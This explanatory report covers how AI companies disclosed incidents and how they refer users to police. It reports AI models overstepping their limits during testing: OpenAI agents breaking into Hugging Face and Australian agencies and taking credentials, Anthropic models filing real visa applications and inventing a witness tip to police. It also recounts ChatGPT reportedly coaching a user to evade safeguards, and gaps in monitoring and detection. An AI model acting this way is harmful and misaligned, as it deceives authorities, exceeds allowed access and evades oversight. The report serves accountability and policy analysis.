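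OpenAI's wording probably added to the delay. It wrote about a "security vulnerability" and said a model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. Researchers write like this when they report a flaw under coordinated disclosure, and the recipient then first has to check that the flaw exists. The more urgent news was that an agent had already used the flaw twelve weeks earlier. OpenAI did explain further on that the model had read internal files and left a test file behind, and it offered a briefing. But a company reporting a break-in should phone whoever is in charge of security, and Services Australia has a security centre staffed around the clock.

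The first notice may also have been incomplete. OpenAI wrote on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the model had taken login credentials. An agency that relied on the email could reasonably have put off changing its passwords.

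OpenAI told the other three agencies in September: the Victorian Department of Health on the 10th, the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research on the 18th, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on the 24th. It had found the activity at all four agencies in mid-August, roughly six weeks before it told the last of them. According to OpenAI, agents took no records about individual patients or crimes from any of the four, and what they downloaded from the institute appears to have been public already.

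Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the Medicare breach public on 23 September. He said he had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government and had done so in an unacceptable way, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had notified Australian officials on 10 September. That notice was an email to a public inbox, which Albanese evidently did not count as notifying officials.

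OpenAI apologised on 28 September, accepting in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better. It also set up a taskforce of local experts from outside the company, which is due before the end of the year to propose better rules for reporting such cases.

OpenAI sent its next notice to officials sooner after finding the problem, but it had not found the problem any faster. On 1 October, it told the New South Wales government that a model had taken unpublished fire statistics, probably in June, from a service run by the state's parks agency. The public learned of this the next day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) also mentions a notice about a sixth government site.

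On 6 October, Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again before a parliamentary committee. OpenAI promised changes, including immediate incident reporting, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. The government has since ordered its agencies to carry out a rapid review and plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

### Visa applications and a false murder tip

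Two US cases became public on 9 October, when Anthropic released a report on what its models had done during testing and internal use. In the first, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Hoefer explains that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted that instead.

*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the model filed one visa application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. A department official said that all the applications were incomplete, that staff had processed none of them, and that nobody had hacked the department's systems.

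The other case began with a test in which Anthropic asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model wrote in the form that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. The page gave no description of the killer.

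Anthropic said it had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). This explanation identifies a real gap in the instructions, but most people would know not to invent a witness statement without being told. The company has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

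A filter treated the tip, dated 18 July, as spam before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the department in early October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The complaint seems fair even though the filter happened to stop the tip before it did any damage. Anthropic couldn't have known that until it asked. If detectives had received the tip, they might have spent weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist, and the statement could have stayed in the murder file for years. Nothing in the statement showed that a machine had written it, so only Anthropic could have corrected the record.

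Anthropic and the White House task force described the events very differently. Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than its models' earlier break-ins. The task force called the cases "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", then demanded that all AI companies report incidents immediately.

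### The cases on one timeline

The table separates five dates that news reports often run together. All dates are in 2026.

| Case | Event | Detection | Affected party told | Other authorities told | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By Hugging Face, before 16 July; OpenAI recognised its own agents on 20 July | 20 July | Law enforcement by 16 July, from Hugging Face; EU authorities by 18 September, from OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
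| Medicare statistics service | 19 June | By OpenAI, no later than 12 August | 10 September; staff saw the email on 11 September | Prime minister's office and national cyber officials, about 19 September | 23 September by the prime minister |
| Three other Australian agencies | June | By OpenAI, mid-August | 10, 18 and 24 September | Dates not announced | 28 September by OpenAI, which named all of them |
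| New South Wales fire statistics | Probably June | By OpenAI, during its wider review | 1 October | State officials, 1 October | 2 October by OpenAI |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By Anthropic, late September | 8 October | White House task force, 9 October | 9 October, through a State Department official |
| Philadelphia murder tip | 18 July | By Anthropic, late September | Early October | White House task force, 9 October | 9 October by Anthropic, without naming the department |

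### Who noticed

Of the organisations in the table, only Hugging Face is known to have recognised an attack before a developer told it. It is a technology company with its own automated monitoring, and the agents were very active on its servers. Services Australia apparently noticed nothing for twelve weeks. The police filter in Philadelphia blocked a message, but no one learned where it came from.

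Anthropic's earlier incidents follow the same pattern. In July the company disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. Two of the three had not detected anything when Anthropic contacted them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

Hugging Face's monitoring mattered beyond its own servers, because OpenAI found the Australian cases when it reviewed old runs after the breach. OpenAI's own alert on 19 July might have led to the same review, but it came from activity inside OpenAI's network, and staff at first saw no link to the attack on Hugging Face. By exchanging evidence, the two companies established how far the agents had gone.

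Searching old records is a slow and uncertain way to find incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three break-ins. In August, a fourth break-in, from January, was found in a set of transcripts the company had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. In early September, the company reported finding no more cases of similar or worse severity.

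Anthropic discovered the visa applications and the false tip a few weeks later. It considers both cases less severe, so they don't contradict the September result, but they show how much a search's findings depend on what people are looking for. Security staff recognise the traces of a break-in, whereas a politely worded tip on a police website looks much like any other completed form. OpenAI's review cost more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny, and smaller developers may not be able to afford anything similar.

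Outside testers also find incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute reported one that occurred while it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. GovAI observes that the public has learned about the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government testers, AI companies and the companies that agents broke into, a list that doesn't include mandatory reports to regulators.

### Where the time went

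The delays had different causes, so they need different remedies. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the breach and another 29 to send the email. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after that. In the Philadelphia case, detection took about ten weeks and notification only a week or two. The first visa application went unnoticed for at least sixteen weeks.

A legal deadline would have removed only part of the delay. Under a 72-hour rule like New York's, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still eight weeks after the break-in. In Philadelphia, the same rule would have shortened the eleven-week delay by perhaps a week or so. From the facts made public, however, neither case appears to meet New York's definition of an incident.

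Faster detection would help more, and it looks achievable. OpenAI later ran the automatic checks from its commercial products on records from the Hugging Face breach and found that they would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. It had left such safeguards off during the test to measure what the models could do without them. That is a sensible reason to let a model attempt an attack in a sealed environment, but it doesn't justify turning off monitoring, because a monitor that only alerts a person wouldn't affect the measurement.

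But detection is of little use if the alert stops with the wrong person. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the 27 June decision to let the test continue. Services Australia had a milder version of this problem in September, when its security team knew about the breach several days before national cyber officials did. In both organisations, the first people to see the information apparently treated it as a routine technical matter.

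### Notice that no law clearly required

The companies deserve some credit for these disclosures. California didn't require a report on the Hugging Face breach, and Australia had no dedicated AI safety law. The White House demanded immediate reports only after Anthropic had come forward. The State Department might never have found out that an AI model had sent the twenty incomplete applications it received through a public form.

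Because notice was voluntary, each company also chose when to give it, whom to tell and what to say. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials, when Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it. OpenAI took four weeks to tell Services Australia, which didn't know about the Medicare breach. Outside pressure may explain the difference, but two cases are too few to prove it. The Medicare breach was also smaller, and OpenAI was still working through a huge number of records. But a victim that doesn't know about a breach can't press for answers, so it depends most on the developer to tell it promptly.

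Affected organisations sometimes prefer secrecy too. Anthropic left their names out of its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public learned from a State Department official that the department was affected. In Australia, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready to. These concerns are understandable while a weakness remains unfixed. Once it is fixed, the case for secrecy is much weaker, especially when the affected organisation is a public agency.

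Legislators mostly found out by asking. Without the senator's request in Canberra, Australians would have known that OpenAI's notice was late, but not that it had sat unread in an inbox or how long it took to reach the prime minister's office. In the United States, Representative Casar's office wrote to Anthropic in August to ask whether anyone there or at its testing partner, Irregular, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. Anthropic's reply didn't address the question, so Casar asked again in a second letter.

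## When should a company report a user to the police?

Sometimes the danger comes from the user rather than the AI, and the company has to decide whether to tell the police about a customer who may not have committed any crime. Companies must report child sexual abuse material, but for threats of violence they mostly follow their own rules. OpenAI's rules came under scrutiny in February 2026, when Canadians learned that the company had banned the perpetrator of a mass shooting months before the attack without telling the police.

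### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*. Staff reviewed the account to decide whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it but did not report it to the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

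Giansante recounts that some OpenAI employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert the Canadian police. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026), the software had flagged the conversations several times, but the company's leaders decided that the messages did not meet its threshold.

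On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people, including five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack. After the police released the shooter's name, the company discovered a second ChatGPT account that its system for catching returning banned users had missed.

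David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said the shooting could have been prevented. That may be true, but nobody can know what the police would have done with a report in June 2025. They might have found guns in the home and removed them, or had a short conversation and closed the file. OpenAI's decision left the judgement to people who could see only the chats, whereas the police could have checked for firearms, earlier calls to the house and concerns from teachers.

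The chatbot may have been part of the problem too. In September the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and had advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction (summarised in The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety*, 2026). If the report is accurate, the conversations revealed a hazard in the model as well as a dangerous user. Banning the user didn't fix that hazard, and calling the police wouldn't have either.

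Outsiders still can't check much of this. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for its policies and for details of the shooter's interactions with ChatGPT. The commissioner's office says OpenAI didn't comply, so the office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to hand over the material. OpenAI is challenging that order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

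### What OpenAI changed

Canadian ministers met OpenAI's representatives on 24 February and came away "disappointed", as reported in Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. O'Leary's letter followed two days later. It set out three changes that bear on referrals:

- a more flexible threshold, so that OpenAI may refer a user who never mentions the target, means and timing of an attack
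- a direct point of contact with the Canadian police
- better detection of banned users who open new accounts

O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June, but also that the company had begun refining those criteria with outside experts "several months ago". Global News asked when the changes took effect and got no answer. If they took effect before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned for violence, and might have referred this one in time. A company that lowers its threshold for referral should probably review recent cases that fell just short of the old one. There would be far fewer of these than the conversations it scans every day.

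The old threshold required a threat to be both credible, meaning the person may well carry it out, and imminent, meaning that could happen soon. The attack came more than seven months after the ban, so OpenAI's reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent in June. Imminence is a reasonable test for whether to call an emergency line, but a less reasonable one for whether to tell the police at all, because a person can prepare for an attack over many months. The new policy still refers to "imminent" risk, even though reviewers no longer need to see a date or a plan.

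### How a referral works

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the company's procedure. Software scans conversations for signs of trouble, using tools that range from lists of forbidden terms to AI models that reason about what a user means. When the software flags a conversation, trained staff review it along with what came before it and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user, or pass the case to investigators.

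Suppose three people tell a chatbot that they want to hurt everyone in their office. One is writing a thriller, another has just lost a job and is venting, and the third is planning an attack. The software may well flag all three. A reviewer can probably recognise the novelist from earlier chapters in the chat, but the other two are harder to tell apart, because the person venting may own a gun and the planner may never mention buying one.

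The investigators assess the remaining cases against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts when a case is difficult. If they find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

The company then has to find the right police force. It may know only the user's email address and rough location, which the user can disguise. This year OpenAI passed information about a Brazilian user to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. A direct contact saves time and makes it more likely that someone reads the message. The false murder tip that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police ended up in a spam filter, and a genuine warning sent through a public form could end up there too.

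After a company reports a user, the police decide whether to visit the person, open an investigation, seek a court order for more of the chat records, or do nothing. OpenAI's published procedure ends with the notification and doesn't mention the police telling the company whether the warning was right. Without that information, reviewers can't learn from their mistakes. Users can appeal against a ban, but that won't help someone the police have already visited.

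OpenAI can also warn people other than the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's get an alert if the company deactivates the teenager's account over violence. A parent may know whether there is a gun in the house and can act that evening. But some parents contribute to the problem, and the alerts don't cover adult users. In April OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact for times when they may need support.

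### Anthropic, Google and the "diary"

The privacy policies of Google and Anthropic broadly allow them to share a user's information when they believe this is necessary to protect someone's safety. Users can learn from these policies that a company might report them to the police, but not how likely or imminent the harm must be. OpenAI's policy is more specific, though two reviewers could still disagree about what counts as "imminent and credible".

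Anthropic does report users to the police. In autumn 2026 a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, was arrested after allegedly telling Claude, the company's chatbot, about a plan to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's software had flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and told the local police, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). Prosecutors charged the woman with making a written threat of violence, a serious crime in Florida.

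The sheriff said the woman admitted using Claude like a "diary", and Wilkins adds that she was apparently unaware that Anthropic's staff could read it. A court may have to consider whether someone can threaten a sheriff's office by typing something they believe is private. This matters for other referrals too, because a company can reasonably want the police to check on the safety of a user who has committed no crime. If the conversation itself is treated as a crime, that check turns into a prosecution.

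A company that refers a user to the police should send both sides of the relevant exchange, because the AI's replies can greatly change the meaning of what the user typed. "Yes, and then he shoots them" is alarming as an answer to "What are you planning?" but less so as an answer to "How should the chapter end?" In the Brazilian case, the police arrested a 36-year-old farmer who, they said, had talked to ChatGPT for two months about killing his young son and attacking officers. He spent 54 days in custody before his release in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies the charges and says that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed.

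### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October, OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It said the referrals were helping to disrupt "violent plots" and linked to news reports on two cases, the Brazilian one and a cyberstalking case in Florida.

OpenAI's figure of over 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026 is hard to interpret alone. The company didn't break it down by country or type of threat, give a figure for any earlier quarter, or say how many referrals led to arrests or charges (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It also didn't say how many users or conversations the referrals came from. If ChatGPT had 500 million users, 200 referrals would amount to one for every 2.5 million of them. That might mean OpenAI is careful, it misses a lot, or few people tell a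 chatbot about plans to kill.

OpenAI has promised to publish the first of its six-monthly Community Safety Reports in early 2027. It will cover the second half of 2026 and describe how the company detects and responds to violence, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country, or the number of accounts it bans. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which the police found a real danger, but OpenAI can publish that only if the police tell the company what they found.

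### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something very rare. The following numbers are invented to show the effect, and nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning a serious attack, and the company has a detector that flags 99% of the planners and only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 planners and about a million other users, so only about one flagged user in a thousand would be planning an attack. If the company reported every flagged user, the police would investigate about a million innocent people to find the 990 planners.

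Human review removes most of the false alarms. Suppose reviewers pass on to investigators 90% of the planners and 1% of the innocent people whose cases they see. Under a strict threshold, investigators then refer 60% of the remaining planners and 1% of the remaining innocent people to the police. Under a looser one, they refer 85% and 10%.

| Stage | Planners | Other people | Share who are planners |
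|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by software | 990 | about 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Kept after human review | 891 | about 10,000 | 8% |
| Referred under the strict threshold | 535 | about 100 | 84% |
| Referred under the looser threshold | 757 | about 1,000 | 43% |

The strict threshold looks much better if the company wants to avoid bothering innocent people, since most of its referrals are right. But it misses 465 of the 1,000 planners, almost all of whom the software had correctly flagged. With the looser threshold, the company catches about 220 more planners, but the police also visit 900 more innocent people, roughly four for each extra planner. Whether that is worthwhile depends mainly on what the police do when they arrive. Stopping an attack may justify four calm conversations with innocent people, but it does not justify four armed raids.

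Tumbler Ridge resembles the cases in which a company reviews an account but decides it doesn't meet the threshold for reporting to the police. The software flagged the account and a person reviewed it, so a more sensitive detector wouldn't have changed the decision in June, though it might have found the second account.

Reviewing a million flags at ten minutes each would also take about 167,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 100 people. A company that hired fewer people to save money could end up with tired reviewers approving or dismissing cases at a glance.

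The example is optimistic in some ways. It counts each user once, but people have many conversations. If the 0.1% error rate applied to each conversation and everyone had 100 a year, the software would wrongly flag about 95 million people, so a real detector has to be much more precise. The example also treats the mistakes at each stage as unrelated. But the software, the reviewer and the investigator all work from the same words, so a planner who writes vaguely or pretends to be a novelist may get past all three. All three will also miss a planner who runs an open-weight model at home.

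OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter would come to about 800 a year. Most of the users referred could be people with real plans, as under the strict threshold, or people who were venting.

### Canada's bill

Canada had a bill on online harms before the shooting, but it lapsed in 2025. It covered social media but exempted private messages, and it didn't require companies to search for harmful content. *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (Geist, 2026) explains that ministers added these limits after critics attacked an earlier plan to monitor users and quickly report them to the police. A conversation with a chatbot is much more like a private message than a public post, so extending the old bill to chatbots would have meant removing the protections that made it acceptable.

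In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which does cover chatbots. Under the text published by Parliament, if a user expresses an intention to commit an act that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. The same would apply to suicide and self-harm.

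The bill's chatbot rules require a company to disclose the criteria and processes, "if any", that it uses to decide whether to notify the RCMP or another police force, but they do not require it to notify the police. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. Companies that do notify the police must tell a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, how many times they did so, which forces they notified and in what circumstances. The public version must leave out the circumstances and anything else that could harm an investigation.

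These rules would fill some of the gaps in OpenAI's October figure, since the regulator would learn which police forces received the referrals. The regulator would also issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. The wording that triggers disclosure could influence those guidelines. It refers to reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will cause death or serious injury, and doesn't mention imminence. Guidelines based on it would set a much lower threshold than OpenAI's.

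Employees could also complain to the regulator about their company's compliance and ask it to keep their names confidential. An OpenAI employee who disagreed with a decision not to report a user to the police could then raise the concern outside the company, although a complaint to a regulator may be too slow to prevent a shooting.

Companies that break the law could face penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and higher fines for offences such as misleading the regulator. But the law would apply only to some chatbots. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) lists the conditions, including that the public can reach the chatbot online and that it can simulate a sustained human-like relationship. The chatbot must also have enough users or be designated by the government. The law would probably not cover a pharmacy's chatbot or a model that someone runs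 on a private computer.

The bill is not yet law. A House of Commons committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November, and on 1 December the culture minister, Marc Miller, said he was open to "reasonable" amendments (Karadeglija (2026), *Government open to amending digital safety bill*). Most of the argument has been about a different part of the bill, which would ban children under 16 from social media. Even if Parliament passes C-34 soon, the guidelines will take time. An opposition MP told the House that, by the government's own estimates, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start operating (quoted in Geist (2026), *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*).

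The Government of British Columbia (2026) wants the bill passed quickly and asks for a say in the guidelines. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies face "a clear line to accountability". The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies to technology companies as it does to others. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, agrees that the Code doesn't need to change. He argues that C-34 would make cases against AI companies easier to bring because it would give the companies definite legal duties.

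Courts may address this question before the regulator does. Families have sued OpenAI in California, and the province was preparing its own case in July, according to AFP's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* (2026). JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) notes that it is uncertain whether OpenAI had any legal duty to report the account. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April for the failure to report it.

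### The case for a legal duty

Supporters of a legal duty often compare AI companies with therapists. The best-known precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969, a student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational, and he later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

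The comparison with therapists is weaker support for a duty on AI companies than it first appears. A therapist has training, meets the patient and can ask more questions, while a reviewer at an AI company reads a transcript from a stranger, one of hundreds of millions of users. The court also required therapists to take reasonable care, which can mean warning the victim, and not simply to call the police. Someone did call the police in the Tarasoff case, but the victim was still killed. A threat against a whole school is harder to handle because there is no single person to warn.

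The principle that confidentiality has limits when someone's life is in danger applies to AI companies too. It applies most strongly after a trained employee has read the conversation and concluded that the danger is real. The company then knows about a danger that the potential victims don't, and its promise of privacy to the user is a weak reason for keeping quiet.

Another argument for the national minimum threshold Eby wants is that all companies would follow the same one. At present, one company might report a user to the police for a message that another would only ban them for. People planning an attack could also choose the company least likely to report them. A common threshold would reduce both problems but not remove them, because companies would still differ in how well they detect and review threats.

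Accountability may be the strongest argument for a legal standard. Giansante points out that banks must report transactions linked to money laundering and health professionals have reporting duties too, while AI companies set their own thresholds and face no penalty for getting them wrong. She thinks this will continue to favour inaction. The lawsuits and public anger after Tumbler Ridge now push companies towards reporting, but unpredictably and only after people have died. With a legal standard, companies would know in advance what they had to do, and everyone else could judge them by it.

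### The case against

The main objection to a duty to report is privacy. Geist argues that a question typed into a chatbot is hard to distinguish from a search query, a text message or an email, and should get the same protection from monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic already scan conversations to enforce their own rules, so a duty to report what they find wouldn't in itself add any scanning. But a penalty for every missed threat would give companies good reason to scan more, keep records longer and have staff read more private conversations.

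Lawmakers could limit the duty to report to threats that a human reviewer had read. This would protect users from a general search, but it would give companies a reason to employ fewer reviewers, since they couldn't be punished for failing to report threats that nobody had read. The law would then also need to set a minimum standard for review, which would bring back some of the monitoring that the limit was meant to avoid.

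Companies might also report too much. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal group that opposes C-34, argues in the Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions* that large penalties and vague duties will push companies to send the police conversations that pose no real threat. The police would then receive private conversations that they would normally need a judge's permission to obtain. A separate Canadian bill on police access to data would confirm that officers can accept volunteered information without a court's approval, according to CKPG Today.

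Neilson overstates what C-34 requires, since it sets no penalty for failing to notify the police. The objection is much stronger against a true reporting duty. If a company faced a heavy fine for each missed attacker but no penalty for mistaken reports, it would refer nearly all of the 10,000 innocent people who remained after human review in the illustrative example. A fair law would have to treat careless reports as failures too, perhaps by requiring the company to publish how many of its referrals were groundless.

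A mistaken report can also get someone hurt. Officers who hear that a person is planning a shooting have to assume the person is armed. The person may be in a mental health crisis, or the company may have the wrong address. OpenAI hasn't published what happened after its referrals, so the size of this risk is unknown. Police can reduce the risk by sending people trained in threat assessment, and a company can help by saying plainly what it doesn't know. Police should respond differently to "This user described a shooting but has not mentioned owning a weapon" than to "This user is planning a shooting".

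People who fear a visit from the police may also stop talking about violent thoughts. Some of them have no intention of acting and might accept a suggestion to call a crisis line. If they stay silent, or move to a model that nobody monitors, the company loses the chance to help them. People still see therapists, who sometimes break confidentiality, but therapists normally explain the limits at the start. The woman in Florida apparently didn't know that anyone could read her chats. Chatbot companies could tell users in plain words when staff may read a conversation and when they may call the police. Some people planning violence would then be more careful, so the companies would catch fewer of them. That seems acceptable, because users would learn about the monitoring anyway once the first arrests reached the news.

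### Proposals in between

Some proposals would take part of the decision away from the company without requiring it to report every threat. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister and Altman discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should know, according to Giansante. These experts would understand local services and wouldn't work for a company worried about its reputation. They couldn't read a million flags, but a modest team could handle the roughly 11,000 cases left after human review in the example, or about 30 a day worldwide. However, more strangers would read private conversations, and urgent cases can't wait for a panel. A company could call the police directly in an emergency and send the experts cases that look credible but not imminent, as the Tumbler Ridge account seems to have been.

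Canada's system for banks offers another model. Banks report suspicious transactions to FINTRAC, a financial intelligence agency, which analyses the reports before passing anything to the police. A similar office for threats of violence could compare reports from several AI companies and identify people reported by more than one. It would also hold sensitive records, mostly about people who had done nothing wrong, so it would need strict rules on access and deletion.

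Geist would start with a law that makes companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. C-34's disclosure rules partly do this. Disclosure would let the public compare companies' reporting thresholds before a disaster, without new monitoring, though it won't by itself make a company report anyone. It would be a better basis than a single terrible case for deciding whether to require reporting.

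The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy also warns against putting reporting first, saying that this neglects how companies design their chatbots. Its summary of *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* calls for compulsory risk assessments, published plans for reducing risks and an independent regulator. OpenAI has since made some design changes. In October it announced that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks and would be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence.

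These measures apply to everyone, so they work even when nobody can tell which users are dangerous. But historians, novelists and worried parents will also get less complete answers. The measures can't replace a referral to the police when a reviewer believes someone is about to kill, but they address the chatbot's responses, which the police can't change. A conversation like the ones reported from Tumbler Ridge should therefore go to the engineers who maintain the model's safeguards as well as to the staff who decide whether to call the police.

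## What do police and prosecutors need from AI companies?

US companies must report child sexual abuse material, and they must hand over a user's conversations when a court orders it. Both processes are better organised than the voluntary referrals companies make over threats of violence, but many of the abuse reports are useless to investigators. Prosecutors and regulators are also investigating AI companies, so a company may be helping an authority that is building a case against it.

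### Reporting child sexual abuse material

US companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) when they become aware of it on their services. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and "online enticement", in which an adult contacts a child for sexual purposes. The law doesn't require companies to search for the material, but many do. They compare files with a list of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images that analysts have confirmed as abuse.

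The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit. If someone in Brazil uploads an abuse image to an American chatbot, the company sends NCMEC the file and what it knows about the account. NCMEC works out where the user is, labels the image if it is new, and makes the report available to the Brazilian police. It has partnerships with police in 170 countries, and 77% of the reports in 2025 concerned users outside the United States, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

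Reporting through NCMEC saves companies from having to find the right police force, which OpenAI had to do through the FBI when it reported a Brazilian user over threats of violence. NCMEC also sorts the reports, and flagged more than 53,000 of the 21.3 million it received in 2025 as urgent.

### How many AI-related reports can police use?

The number of CyberTipline reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 increase came from Amazon, which scanned its AI training data and reported more than 1.1 million suspected child sexual abuse images. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, explains that Amazon's reports were matches to known images of real children, so they aren't evidence that people were using AI to generate new ones.

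The breakdown below comes from NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. NCMEC rounds the figures down, so they add up to slightly less than the total.

| What the report described | Reports in 2025 | Share of 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected images in Amazon's training data | 1,100,000 | 73% |
| A user applying AI to an abuse file, with no text prompt included | 145,000 | 10% |
| Some link to AI, but not enough detail to tell what | 133,000 | 9% |
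| A user trying to generate abuse images from a file and a text prompt | 30,000 | 2% |
| Images in other training data | 12,000 | 0.8% |
| A user making or possessing AI-generated abuse images | 7,000 | 0.5% |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 | 0.2% |

NCMEC doesn't give the share of AI-related reports that police could act on, but it was at most about 27%, because Amazon's reports contained nothing actionable about an offender or victim. About 182,000 reports, or 12%, were about users who possessed, made or tried to make such images. The number of useful leads is probably closer to this figure, though some of these reports may also lack a name or place. Across the whole CyberTipline, NCMEC classed about four in five reports as containing enough information for police to work with.

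Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that its reports wouldn't be actionable, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Amazon said only that the material came from outside sources. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said the volume "begs a lot of questions about where the data is coming from" (quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026)). If Amazon had identified the sources, NCMEC could have asked whoever hosted the images to remove them, even if police had no suspect to investigate.

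More recent figures measure different things. OpenAI made 126,597 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. The company may report the same user or image several times and send follow-up reports, so this total isn't a count of offenders. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that identifies abuse images, found 6,310 AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The IWF's numbers are much smaller, but they are better evidence that people are making more of this material.

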